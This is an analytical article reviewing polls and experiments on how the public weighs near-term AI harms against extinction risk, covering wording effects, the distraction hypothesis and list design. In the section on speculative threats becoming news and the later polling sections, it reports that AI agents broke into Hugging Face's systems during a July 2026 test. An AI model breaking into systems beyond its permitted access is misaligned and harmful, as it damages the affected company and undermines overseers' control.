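A decisive test would include a worried statement about an AI danger that doesn't exist and count how many people agreed with it. In the first wave, the researchers did something similar on another subject. They invented the term "Globally neutral advocacy" and estimated that 8% of US adults would claim to have heard of it. They had already excluded respondents who repeatedly picked fake items or failed attention checks, and they kept 4,890 of the 8,034 people who began the survey. If a similar share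 of people agreed with any worried statement about AI, they would inflate the correlation somewhat but couldn't account for most of it. The share might be larger for AI, where a false statement could sound much more plausible. The think tank's reading seems right for most respondents, but it rests on correlations, and a real concern about AI in general can be too vague to support a preference between particular threats.

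### The same wording half a year later

Three of the four statements appeared in both waves, and average agreement with them hardly changed, though support for acceleration rose very slightly. In both waves, people agreed most with the danger statement and somewhat less with the one putting ethics first, and on average they rejected acceleration. In Rethink Priorities' *Pulse 2024* (2024), older adults agreed more than younger ones with the risk statements and were especially negative about acceleration. Rethink Priorities reported the same age pattern in 2025.

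In the first wave, white respondents were the only racial group that reliably rated the danger statement above the one putting ethics first. Rethink Priorities found that support for the ethics statement was about the same across racial groups, although groups that suffer more from biased algorithms might be expected to support it more. The groups differed more in how they rated the danger.

The data on worry cover a longer period because Rethink Priorities had asked the same question in 2023, first in an April poll of 2,444 adults. The table gives percentages. For 2023 and 2025, the last row is 100 minus the sum of the other rows.

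| How much people worry about AI | April 2023 | July–September 2024 | February–April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 27 | 19 | 19 |
| Only a little bit | 44 | 41 | 37 |
| A fair amount | 21 | 27 | 29 |
| A lot, or nearly all the time | 8 | 14 | 15 |

The researchers summarised these changes as a probability of superiority, which is the chance that a random person from one survey is more worried than a random person from another, with ties split evenly. A value of 0.5 means no difference. Worry rose between April 2023 and early 2025, with a value of 0.59, but had nearly levelled off by the end, with a value of 0.51 for early 2025 compared with the previous wave.

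Changing the wording of the ethics statement moved the average by 0.4 points within a single wave, while answers to unchanged statements moved very little over half a year of AI news. Anyone comparing two polls taken a few months apart therefore has reason to check the wording before concluding that public opinion has changed. These are group averages, so they can't show whether individuals kept the same view.

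The steadiness may also not have lasted. In June 2026, Pew Research Center found that 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reports that worry about job losses was also rising. None of Pulse's four statements was mainly about jobs, so a survey focused on bias and privacy could miss a change in which near-term harms worry people.

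### Why some people rejected the extinction statement

Pulse doesn't include people's reasons for their ratings. Rethink Priorities considered adding an open-ended question about threats, but found it too slow and expensive for a survey of that size. In 2023, however, it had collected written reasons from people who rejected a public statement on extinction.

The statement, from the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When Rethink Priorities asked the public about it, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. David Moss and Willem Sleegers then showed the statement to a new sample and asked people to explain their answers. This time 31% disagreed. The researchers sorted these opponents' explanations by theme, and an explanation could count under more than one.

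| Reason for disagreeing | Share of opponents (%) |
|---|---|
| Other priorities are more important | 36 |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4 |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6 |
| Humans will keep AI under control | 8.8 |
| AI has benefits | 8.8 |
| AI isn't capable of such harm | 5.0 |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9 |
| AI has no physical form | 0.6 |

People who gave the most common reason, that other priorities matter more, mostly named problems other than AI. Many wrote about nuclear war and pandemics, which they had just read about in the statement, and climate change also came up often. Some opponents who ruled out extinction did see grounds for concern about other risks from AI, but Moss and Sleegers gave no separate figure for this group. None of the eight themes they identified was that present harms from AI matter more, which is the argument AI ethics researchers make against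 AI safety. That argument has divided researchers for years, but it seems to have occurred to few members of the public without prompting.

The sample was small. The last row of the table represents two people, which implies about 340 opponents. The 36% of them who preferred other priorities were therefore about 120 people, or 11% of everyone who answered. The researchers also didn't code the comments of people who agreed with the statement, some of whom may have thought bias or job losses just as urgent as extinction.

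About half of the opponents (49.7%) wrote that other priorities were more important, that AI was not a threat yet, or both. Some said that other threats were more immediate. The total counts the 7.9% who gave both reasons only once. The press release gives 7.9% as the share who thought AI was not yet a threat, which appears to be a mix-up with this overlap. People with these objections could still be concerned about AI later, and some might support rules on dangerous AI.

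As in the longer ethics statement, the comparison gave people another reason to disagree. A person could think extinction from AI was possible and worth some effort to prevent, but disagree with the statement because it put that risk alongside nuclear war. Rethink Priorities didn't test a version without the comparison, so we can't tell how much it reduced agreement.

The reasons people give also aren't always their real ones. Someone may dislike the statement on instinct and then look for an argument, and the statement itself mentioned pandemics and nuclear war. That might help explain why opponents most often said other priorities were more important, but it would not easily explain the difference by age. Among opponents younger than the median age, 43.3% gave this reason, compared with 27.8% of the older ones. The researchers found this while looking through many possible differences,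 so it needs confirming in a larger sample. They suggest that younger people were thinking of climate change and other progressive causes, which compete with AI for attention whether the threat from AI is near or distant.

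## Experiments that change what people read before answering

AI ethics researchers are not the only people who claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A week later the *Washington Post* quoted critics who thought campaigners obsessed over one kind of catastrophe and ignored many others. The UK House of Lords was milder, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. It accepted that a catastrophe was possible, but called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from problems such as cyber attacks and disinformation.

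The claim that talk of extinction distracts from AI's immediate harms can mean that policymakers neglect bias because they are focused on extinction, or that ordinary people worry less about bias after reading about extinction. A survey can test only the claim about ordinary people. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested it with 10,800 participants in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

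### Headlines about catastrophe, present harm or progress

Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments in 2024. In each, some participants read five headlines, with short introductory texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about AI's present dangers or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in how sensational they were.

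| Experiment | Date in 2024 | Participants | Main ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 February | 3,000 in the US | Capability (1 to 5) |
| 2 | 21 May | 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK | Likelihood and impact (1 to 10) |
| 3 | 13 June | 4,800 in the US | Capability (both scales), likelihood and impact (1 to 10) |

For capability, participants rated "how likely you think it is AI will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed up how probable a problem was with how bad it would be, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each problem was in the next ten years and "How significant would be the impact of each outcome, if it were to occur?" The third experiment included all three questions.

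Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They balanced the samples for ideology and gender but didn't draw them at random. That matters more for how high the ratings were than for the differences between groups.

### Near-term harms seem likelier, but not worse

In the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing near-term harms than existential ones, and that the near-term harms were more likely to happen. They rated the impact of both about the same. Hoes and Gilardi show the averages in a chart without giving the numbers, so the direction of the differences is clearer than their size.

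They conclude that people are "much more concerned" about immediate risks. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi similarly says that people are much more worried about present risks. But none of the three questions asked about worry. Misinformation is already happening, so almost anyone would rate it more likely in the next ten years than human extinction. Someone could rate the likelihood of extinction at only 3 out of 10 and still be very worried about it.

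The near tie on impact is stranger, since extinction would do far more harm than biased software. The scale may partly explain it, because someone who gives job losses an 8 can put extinction only two points higher, however much worse she thinks it is. Some people may also have read "significant" as meaning significant for society as they know it.

Hoes and Gilardi also found that answers about existential and near-term risks formed two separate clusters, which suggests people weren't just expressing one general unease about AI. The positive correlations in Rethink Priorities' Pulse survey are consistent with this, because distinct attitudes can still be correlated.

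### No sign of a fixed budget of worry

The distraction claim assumes that people have a roughly fixed capacity for worry, so worrying more about extinction means worrying less about other threats, such as bias and job losses. The table shows how the headlines about catastrophe changed each rating. The last column gives p-values corrected for testing many hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and without the correction, three or four would pass the usual 0.05 cut-off by chance alone.

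| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | p | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability, near-term harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, near-term harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
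| Capability, near-term harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, near-term harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, near-term harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact, near-term harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.01 | 0.051 |
| Impact, near-term harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe. The average rating rose by 0.28 on the five-point scale, equivalent to 28 people in 100 answering one step higher. Ratings of six of the seven near-term harms also rose, though only one of those increases remained statistically significant after the correction. A fixed budget of worry would have made these ratings fall. If anything, a frightening story about one danger from AI seems to make its other dangers look slightly more real.

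The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of near-term harms in the second experiment, which only just misses the cut-off after correction. It didn't recur in the third. The p-value of 0.45 there means that the effect was about 0.76 times its standard error, which gives:

standard error ≈ 0.11 / 0.76 ≈ 0.15

margin ≈ 1.96 × 0.15 ≈ 0.29

The true effect in June was therefore probably between −0.18 and +0.40, which excludes a fall of 0.42. The results may differ because half the participants in May were British and each person rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, whereas the participants in June were American and rated all of them. Averaging the two experiments gives a fall of about 0.16, with a margin of roughly 0.2 either way, so a small distraction effect on perceived impact is possible but a large one is unlikely.

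If people can only worry so much, someone newly afraid that AI will cause extinction could worry less about a problem outside AI, such as climate change, and just as much about deepfakes. Hoes and Gilardi asked how important other social issues were, but the article covers only three of their 19 outcomes, and this isn't one of them. The article also gives no effect sizes for the possibility that headlines about present harms make people take extinction less seriously.

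Another weakness is that the control group read nothing, so some of the rise could come from reading about AI at all. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a better comparison, in which some AI experts read warnings by well-known authors while others read a *WIRED* article about AI that never mentioned existential risk. But even if reading about AI in general caused the rise, that would not support the distraction claim, which predicts that concern about near-term harms should fall.

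### Why ratings don't settle a forced choice

Suppose two people both rate job losses 9 for likelihood and 7 for impact, and extinction 3 for likelihood and 10 for impact. One thinks the government should concentrate on jobs because the losses are nearly certain, and the other thinks it should concentrate on extinction because nobody can undo it. They would look the same in Hoes and Gilardi's data but give opposite answers in AIPI's poll.

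The finding that near-term harms seem more likely therefore doesn't contradict AIPI's majority for the unknown threats. But Hoes and Gilardi's participants, who saw no label calling either kind more dangerous, rated the impact of both about equally. That is another reason to suspect AIPI's labels, though it doesn't confirm the suspicion, because the samples and the lists of harms also differed.

The effect of the headlines also doesn't predict which threat people would choose as more worrying. If concern about extinction rises and concern about bias stays the same, the gap between them narrows, but only people whose own gap was already small could change their answer, and an average doesn't show how many people that is. In the first two experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also used rankings, which are closer to a forced choice, but the article doesn't report the results.

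Gilardi himself draws the conclusion that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'", though that doesn't settle where scarce public money should go first.

### Finding both sides convincing

People can also find arguments on both sides convincing and still strongly favor one side. In February 2024, researchers at the University of Maryland briefed 3,610 registered voters on AI and gave them arguments for and against nine proposals. Experts on each side had reviewed the material. According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024), majorities of Republicans and Democrats found the arguments for regulation convincing. Majorities also found many of the opposing arguments convincing, including that regulation would stifle innovation, that bans would violate freedom of expression and that international agencies might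 abuse their power.

In the end, between 72% and 86% of respondents supported each proposal. If the researchers had asked only whether the arguments were persuasive, they could have reported majorities for either side. An agree/disagree item carries the same risk, because agreeing that "AI could endanger humanity" shows that someone finds the case persuasive but doesn't show what they would give up to reduce the danger.

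Support didn't divide neatly between near-term and long-term threats either. Bans or labels for deepfakes got 83% to 86%, and rules for software that makes decisions about hiring, health care or loans got 72% to 81%. An international agency to inspect large-scale AI projects, the proposal closest to the concerns of AI safety researchers, got 77%, the same as audits of decision-making software. Voters could support all nine proposals because they didn't have to choose among them.

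The voters came from an online panel rather than a random sample. The Maryland researchers also reported no comparison group that answered without the briefing, so we can't tell how many people's answers the arguments changed, or in which direction.

### An evening on extinction at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people before and after they heard the arguments at a March 2026 event, though it covered only extinction. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard University for about 13 minutes on the case that advanced AI could kill everyone. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections such as that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another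 13 minutes. About 180 people were present, and the results cover the 89 whose before and after responses could be matched.

In the main question, respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", assuming that companies carry on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but respondents chose from seven ranges, so the median could move only by jumping from one range to another. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher answer the second time and 6 gave a lower one.

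How far people moved depended on how much they said they had already heard about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Went up (%) | Went down (%) | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39 | 10 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22 | 3 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 20 | −4 |

Before the talk, people's estimates were not significantly related to their familiarity with the subject. Afterwards, newcomers gave higher estimates than experts. We would expect this if newcomers had little basis for their first estimates, and it suggests that opinions about long-term threats may be easiest to change among people who have thought about them least, which probably describes most of the public. The expert result is weak evidence because it comes from only two people. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the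 event, when an hour of argument may have changed how much people thought they had known.

This audience was unusual because people had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% agreed before the talk that extinction from AI should be a global priority. Half of those present aren't in the matched results, and those who stayed to answer twice may have liked the talk more. Some may also have given a higher number to be polite, although the poll was anonymous. There was no comparison group, and one of the two researchers was the speaker. Above all, Kestin and Soares didn't ask about near-term harms, so their survey can't show whether the talk distracted anyone from them.

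### Frightening content and human-like language

Some critics worry more about the language of AI stories than about their subject. They argue that writing about what AI "thinks" or "decides" makes it seem more capable than it is. If that were true, two polls could get different answers about losing control of AI just because one described it in more human terms.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run between January and May 2026. The researchers gave Americans seven or eight pages of articles about either chatbot technology or recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films. One version of the chatbot articles said that nobody knew how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody knew "the mechanisms behind them". After the researchers dropped people who failed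 a reading test, 815 participants remained, none with a background in computer science.

The choice of language made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues compared 13 outcomes, including agreement that humans might lose control of AI, and combined the results for both technologies. The evidence favoured no effect for 12 outcomes and was inconclusive for the other. Writing that AI "decides" something instead of "produces" it therefore probably won't change poll answers much, at least if each respondent reads the question once.

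Another 97 of the participants read unedited excerpts about catastrophic risks, which the researchers called the Doomsday packet. Afterward, they had a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which show how many times more likely the data are if views changed than if they didn't. The Bayes factor was about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing. The result was inconclusive for losing control of AI, which the excerpts were largely about.

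The change in people's view of AI's effect on society is the firmer of the two, because Hou and colleagues asked the same question before and after. For safety testing and loss of control, they asked different questions each time, always in the same order, so a change could come partly from the questions. The Doomsday group also provides slight evidence on the distraction claim. Its members' expectations about AI replacing human work didn't fall after they read about catastrophe, and the evidence favoured no change by a factor of 7. However, these questions asked whether AI would match or replace people such as doctors and teachers, not whether respondents found that worrying.

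Other experiments suggest that content matters more than presentation. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, people who read about AI as social progress supported it more than people who read about it as a Pandora's box, but pictures of menacing film robots made no difference. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested only a near-term subject, telling some of their 2,142 American participants that AI was good for the environment and others that it was bad. The favourable message reduced support for regulation and raised support for subsidies, so what people read can change their opinions about AI's present effects as well as its distant ones.

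### When a speculative threat becomes news

During a test in July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This gave researchers a real event to describe to participants. At the time, the consultancy Engagious was testing messages on liberal and conservative focus groups, whose members turn a dial to show how they feel about each passage as they hear it.

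In July, Engagious tried to make catastrophe seem plausible by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of the break-in. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the story had a "sizable persuasive effect", and people who had not heard it before were often horrified. They also began to name films, from *2001: A Space Odyssey* to *Maximum Overdrive*, although the new script itself had mentioned Hollywood.

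This fits the distinction Prunkl and Whittlestone draw between how certain a harm is and how severe it is. The catastrophe in the script was presumably no worse in August than in July, but it had become easier to believe. If that explains the reaction, the public seems to worry more about near-term harms partly because it doubts that long-term threats are real, and news could change that. It would also help explain why extinction was the weakest theme in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* in late 2025, before people knew of an incident like this.

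That is a strong conclusion to draw from a few focus groups. Engagious published no figures, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds, replacing the argument that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising. It always covered current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children before catastrophe, so its results don't show how people would react to the break-in on its own. In the first round, people supported the six proposed regulations whether or not catastrophe worried them, so the order of the threats hardly mattered, at least for those policies.

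### How long the changes last

No published experiment appears to have measured how long people's views of one kind of AI threat stay changed after they read about the other. Hoes and Gilardi questioned each participant once and barred them from the later experiments. Kestin and Soares repeated their questions the same evening, and Hou and colleagues repeated theirs in the same session.

If the effects of reading an article fade within days, a poll taken just after an alarming story could differ from one taken two weeks later, even with identical wording. If the effects last, small shifts could add up as people read more stories, a possibility that Hou and colleagues raise for human-like language. To find out, researchers would have to give one group articles about catastrophe and another group ordinary articles about AI, then ask everyone the same questions about near-term and long-term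 threats that day and again some weeks later. Both groups would be exposed to other news in the meantime, so it should not bias the comparison.

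## Polls that rate or rank many AI risks

Most pollsters who ask about the dangers of AI offer a list instead of two opposed positions. In a two-way choice like AIPI's, one threat can gain support only if the other or "don't know" loses it. When people rate each item on a list, every threat can score high. When they pick one item, the result depends on the other items on the list and how finely the pollster divided the risks.

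### How a list can change the winner

Suppose, in an invented example, that 100 people each pick their biggest worry about AI. For 40 of them it has to do with jobs, for 25 it is misinformation and for 35 it is a catastrophe. A pollster could put any of the three on top without anyone changing their mind:

| List offered (invented figures) | Jobs | Misinformation | Catastrophe | Top item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
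| Three broad items | 40 | 25 | 35 | Job losses |
| Jobs split into three | 15, 13 and 12 | 25 | 35 | Catastrophe |
| Jobs and catastrophe both split | 15, 13 and 12 | 25 | 15, 12 and 8 | Misinformation |

In the second list, people worried about work divide their votes among lower pay, closed factories and fewer graduate jobs. In the third, people worried about catastrophe also divide theirs, among loss of control, an engineered pandemic and a war started by AI. Misinformation then wins with a quarter of the votes. Adding up the votes for related items would remove this effect, but headlines about the "top worry" seldom use such totals.

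Splitting has almost the opposite effect on ratings. People can rate all three job items as frightening, so jobs may fill three of the top places instead of one. Something like this happened in Chapman University's 2026 fear survey. KPQ's *AI Just Cracked America's Top 10 Fears (My Local Ones Differ)* (2026) reports that 51.9% feared AI would harm the political process and 49.7% feared it would hurt the economy. AI was in the top ten twice partly because Chapman asked about it more than once. According to Marketplace, the survey also had items on AI damaging the environment and personal relationships.

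None of those items was about humans losing control of AI or going extinct because of it, so the ranking can't show whether Americans fear such a catastrophe more than damage to politics. The ranks also make small differences look large. Third and seventh place were 2.2 points apart, and fear of a loved one becoming seriously ill was 0.1 points below third place.

Some pollsters limit how many items people can choose. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for example, respondents selected up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. The limit forced respondents to choose between causes only if they thought more than three were likely.

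### Eighteen risks, rated twice

Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, used a much longer list. In October 2023 they asked registered US voters and AI experts about 18 risks in seven classes:

| Class | Risks |
|---|---|
| Economic | Monopolies, economic instability, financial meltdown |
| Ethical | Bias and discrimination, loss of privacy, extreme income inequality |
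| Misuse | Terrorist attacks with biological or chemical weapons, terrorist attacks with AI weapons, cyber attacks |
| Accident | Knowledge deterioration, failures of safety systems |
| Geopolitical | A US–China conflict, a power shift towards authoritarian states, information warfare |
| Environmental | Energy consumption that destabilises the climate |
| Existential | Rule by an AI dystopia, collapse of civilisation, human extinction |

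Respondents used one slider to rate the likelihood of each risk "in the next decade or two", from 0% to 100%, and another to rate its impact, from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic". The risks appeared in random order, which spreads any order effect evenly across the list.

Every question was about "advanced AI", which the introduction described as much more capable than current technology. This wording removed two of the four differences between near-term and long-term threats (timing and the power of the AI) and left the other two (certainty and severity). That makes the comparison cleaner than AIPI's, but the privacy item was about privacy that people might lose to future systems, so the ratings don't show how voters compare a catastrophe with harm that AI is already doing.

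Voters and experts both thought existential risks were much less likely than other kinds of risk, including economic and ethical ones, but also much more damaging. They put economic risks and accidents in the middle on both likelihood and impact. Gruetzemacher and colleagues plot the individual risks on charts but give numbers only for comparisons between classes of risk, so the order of the classes is clearer than the exact order of all 18 risks.

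The size of the gap takes some working out. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give it as a coefficient of −1.489 for likelihood and +0.958 for impact, without naming the unit. They describe using beta regression, a method for answers on a bounded scale, which normally works in log-odds. If it did so here, the odds of an existential risk are the odds of another risk multiplied by e to the power of the coefficient. For a risk that people rate at 60 on both sliders, the odds are 60/40 = 1.5, and an existential risk would get:

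likelihood: 1.5 × e^(−1.489) ≈ 0.34, which is a rating of about 25%

impact: 1.5 × e^(0.958) ≈ 3.9, which is a rating of about 80

The starting value of 60 is only an illustration, but it shows why a severe, unlikely threat can lead a ranking by impact and trail in a ranking by likelihood. It also helps explain why such a threat tends to come last when a question combines likelihood and impact. One simple measure of overall danger is likelihood times impact, which gives 0.60 × 60 = 36 for the ordinary risk and 0.25 × 80 = 20 for the existential one. To match the ordinary risk, the existential risk would need an impact of 36 / 0.25 = 144, but the slider stops at 100.

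The wording may have widened the gap in impact ratings. For the existential risks, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked about the impact of the full event, such as "human extinction". For some other risks, they described a milder event when asking about impact than when asking about likelihood. For example, people first judged how likely a "global financial meltdown" was, then how impactful "financial problems caused by advanced AI" might be. Someone who thought a meltdown would be catastrophic might reasonably have rated mere problems lower.

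Hoes and Gilardi's participants, by contrast, rated near-term and existential threats about equally for impact. The labels could account for some of this difference, since people may reserve the top of a slider that ends in "Catastrophic" for catastrophes but have less reason to do so when rating how "significant" an impact is from 1 to 10. The surveys also used different lists of harms and different samples. Their results for likelihood agree, and that finding seems much more reliable.

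Neither sample in the survey of 18 risks was large. Of 400 voters recruited online, 396 passed the attention checks, and weighting cut the effective sample size by a factor of 2.8, to about 141. That would give a percentage near 50% a margin of ±8.3 points. Gruetzemacher and colleagues invited 8,000 machine-learning researchers to take part as experts, and 118 (1.5%) finished. Those who replied may have been unusually worried or relaxed.

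Voters rated the risks as more likely and more damaging overall than the experts did, and existential risks in particular as more likely. Voters who thought a financial meltdown likely also tended to think catastrophic risks likely, with correlations above 0.5. This link was much weaker among the experts. As in Rethink Priorities' data, much of the public's concern seems to cover both the near-term and long-term threats that the two camps of researchers keep apart.

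Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that governments could best calm public concern by balancing their efforts across all the classes, "effectively nullifying the near-vs-long-term debate". Their data don't fully support this conclusion, because separate ratings don't show how people would divide a limited budget.

### Which message would make people act

Pollsters can make people choose between the items on a long list by showing them a few at a time. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a November 2025 paper by Philip Trippenbach and three colleagues, used a version of this method called maximum difference scaling to test 18 messages. The team wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. On 20 and 21 October, 1,063 Americans answered 15 questions each. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages,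 and respondents picked the most and least compelling.

Messages about jobs came first and messages about children second. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk had the lowest score.

This doesn't show that the existential messages failed to move anyone. The usual score for a message is:

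score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) / times shown

Each question produces one pick of each kind, so the picks cancel out across the whole list and some messages must score below zero. One theme would still have come first and another last if all 18 messages had persuaded people to sign petitions, or if none had any effect.

Four of the six themes were also about harms to people's everyday lives. A question with four random messages had only a 55% chance of including any on existential risk, so the jobs messages often won by beating messages about children or mental health. A theme's average can also depend heavily on one of its three messages. Mental health would have averaged zero without the message "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", which did very badly. However, Trippenbach and his colleagues report that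 the theme mattered more than the way they presented it, which makes it less likely that a single message explains last place.

According to the abstract, existential risk was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it ranked last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Most importantly, the test measured which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by contacting a representative, rather than how dangerous they thought each risk was. A father who is convinced that AI could kill everyone may feel that he can do nothing about it, and choose the message about chatbots and children because he can imagine a law that would help. When people rate worries one at a time, the differences are much smaller. The researchers cite a June 2025 survey of five countries in which 57% were concerned about AI's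 effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships, as well as various polls in which around 60% were concerned about losing control of AI.

The test is limited even as a measure of mobilisation, because respondents said what would move them to act but nobody asked them to sign anything. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely linked a threat to their own job with political action, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain.

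The researchers are unusual in that they take the risk of extinction seriously. They write as members of the AI safety community, say that logical analysis and leading experts support the case for existential risk, and want policies to reduce it. They argue that campaigners should start with jobs, children and other familiar concerns, because the resulting rules on testing, audits and liability could also guard against catastrophe. They make this case before presenting the test as its validation, so they needed existential risk to score low for the test to support their strategy. They also wrote the messages used in the test. But people who fear extinction have little reason to play down the public's fear of it.

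### Two lists that put extinction in different places

The best recent list for comparing near-term harms with extinction comes from an October 2026 poll, taken three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports how many people saw a "high risk" of various consequences from the growth of AI. According to the method note in The Pulse of NH's article of the same title, the poll ran from 9 to 13 October and sampled 2,545 US adults from a panel that Ipsos recruits at random. The margin of error was ±2 points, or ±2.8 for questions that only half the sample answered. The table gives percentages.

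| "High risk" of | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73 | over 50 | over 50 | over 50 |
| Elimination of many jobs | 65 | over 50 | over 50 | over 50 |
| People losing the ability to decide without AI | 62 | 68 | 63 | 55 |
| Greater economic inequality | 54 | 66 | 57 | 36 |
| Human extinction | 33 | 40 | 34 | 24 |

Extinction came last in every party, and by a wide margin overall. But the question didn't separate likelihood from severity. Most people probably took "high risk" to mean a high chance. If so, we can infer little from its last place about how much extinction would matter to them. A third of adults still gave extinction the highest rating, which is a strikingly large share for such a drastic outcome.

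The first item, "AI hacking secure computer systems," is hard to classify as near-term or long-term. It could mean criminals using a chatbot, which is a familiar near-term harm, or agents breaking in on their own, as they did in July, which is much closer to the loss of control that AI safety researchers warn about. If many respondents had the second meaning in mind, counting hacking among the near-term harms would exaggerate their lead.

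A year earlier, extinction had tied for first in a poll that asked a different question. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October. Respondents read about "Expert-level AI", which could work on its own as well as skilled human experts, and "Superhuman AI", which could far exceed the best of them. They said whether each possible danger was a good or bad reason not to develop the technology. Extinction and AI becoming impossible to control were each called a good reason by 66%, and mass unemployment by 61%.

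The two results are compatible because someone who wouldn't call the risk of extinction high can still see a small chance of it as a strong reason not to build something. ABC's wording favours likelier harms and Bryson Gillette's favours more severe ones, much like the two sliders in the survey of 18 risks.

Extinction's lead in the 2025 survey was small, though, and all twelve dangers scored between 59% and 66%. Respondents also rated unemployment as a reason not to build Expert-level AI, but extinction as a reason not to build Superhuman AI, and "Superhuman" may have sounded more alarming. Concentrated power appeared on both lists in slightly different words, and it scored 63% for Expert-level AI and 65% for Superhuman AI. If every danger scored two points higher for Superhuman AI, extinction's lead over unemployment would shrink to about three points.

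Answers varied more with respondents' knowledge of AI than with the threat they were asked about. Bryson Gillette divided respondents by how well they could judge what AI can already do. In the highest-scoring group, 79% called extinction a good reason not to develop Superhuman AI, and 67% called unemployment a good reason not to develop Expert-level AI. In the lowest-scoring group, unemployment came out ahead, with 53% to extinction's 48%. That group had only about 300 people, so the reversal could be chance, but the 12-point gap in the highest-scoring group probably isn't. People who know more about AI may find extinction easier to imagine, or they may have heard more of the arguments for taking it seriously.

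Other polls from autumn 2026 compare threats without using a long list. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that even more worried about people using the models for harm. Human misuse also came first in the Quinnipiac University Poll's forced choice. It is encouraging that the rating and the forced choice agree, but both threats can be either near-term or long-term, so the agreement doesn't show which of those worries people more.

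### Whether the 2026 incidents changed opinion

Differences between polls from before and after July 2026 don't necessarily show the effect of the break-in. In late May and early June, 27% of voters called human extinction from AI likely (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In October, 33% of adults told ABC that the risk was high. The six-point difference could come entirely from the change in threshold from "likely" to "high risk" and the change in population from voters to adults.

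Comparisons over longer periods have the same problem. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported on a poll that asked whether AI could threaten civilisation. The Politico poll that The Express Tribune reported in September 2026 asked about a stronger claim, that AI could destroy humanity, but its figure counts people who saw at least a moderate risk. It is therefore unclear which wording should get the higher figure.

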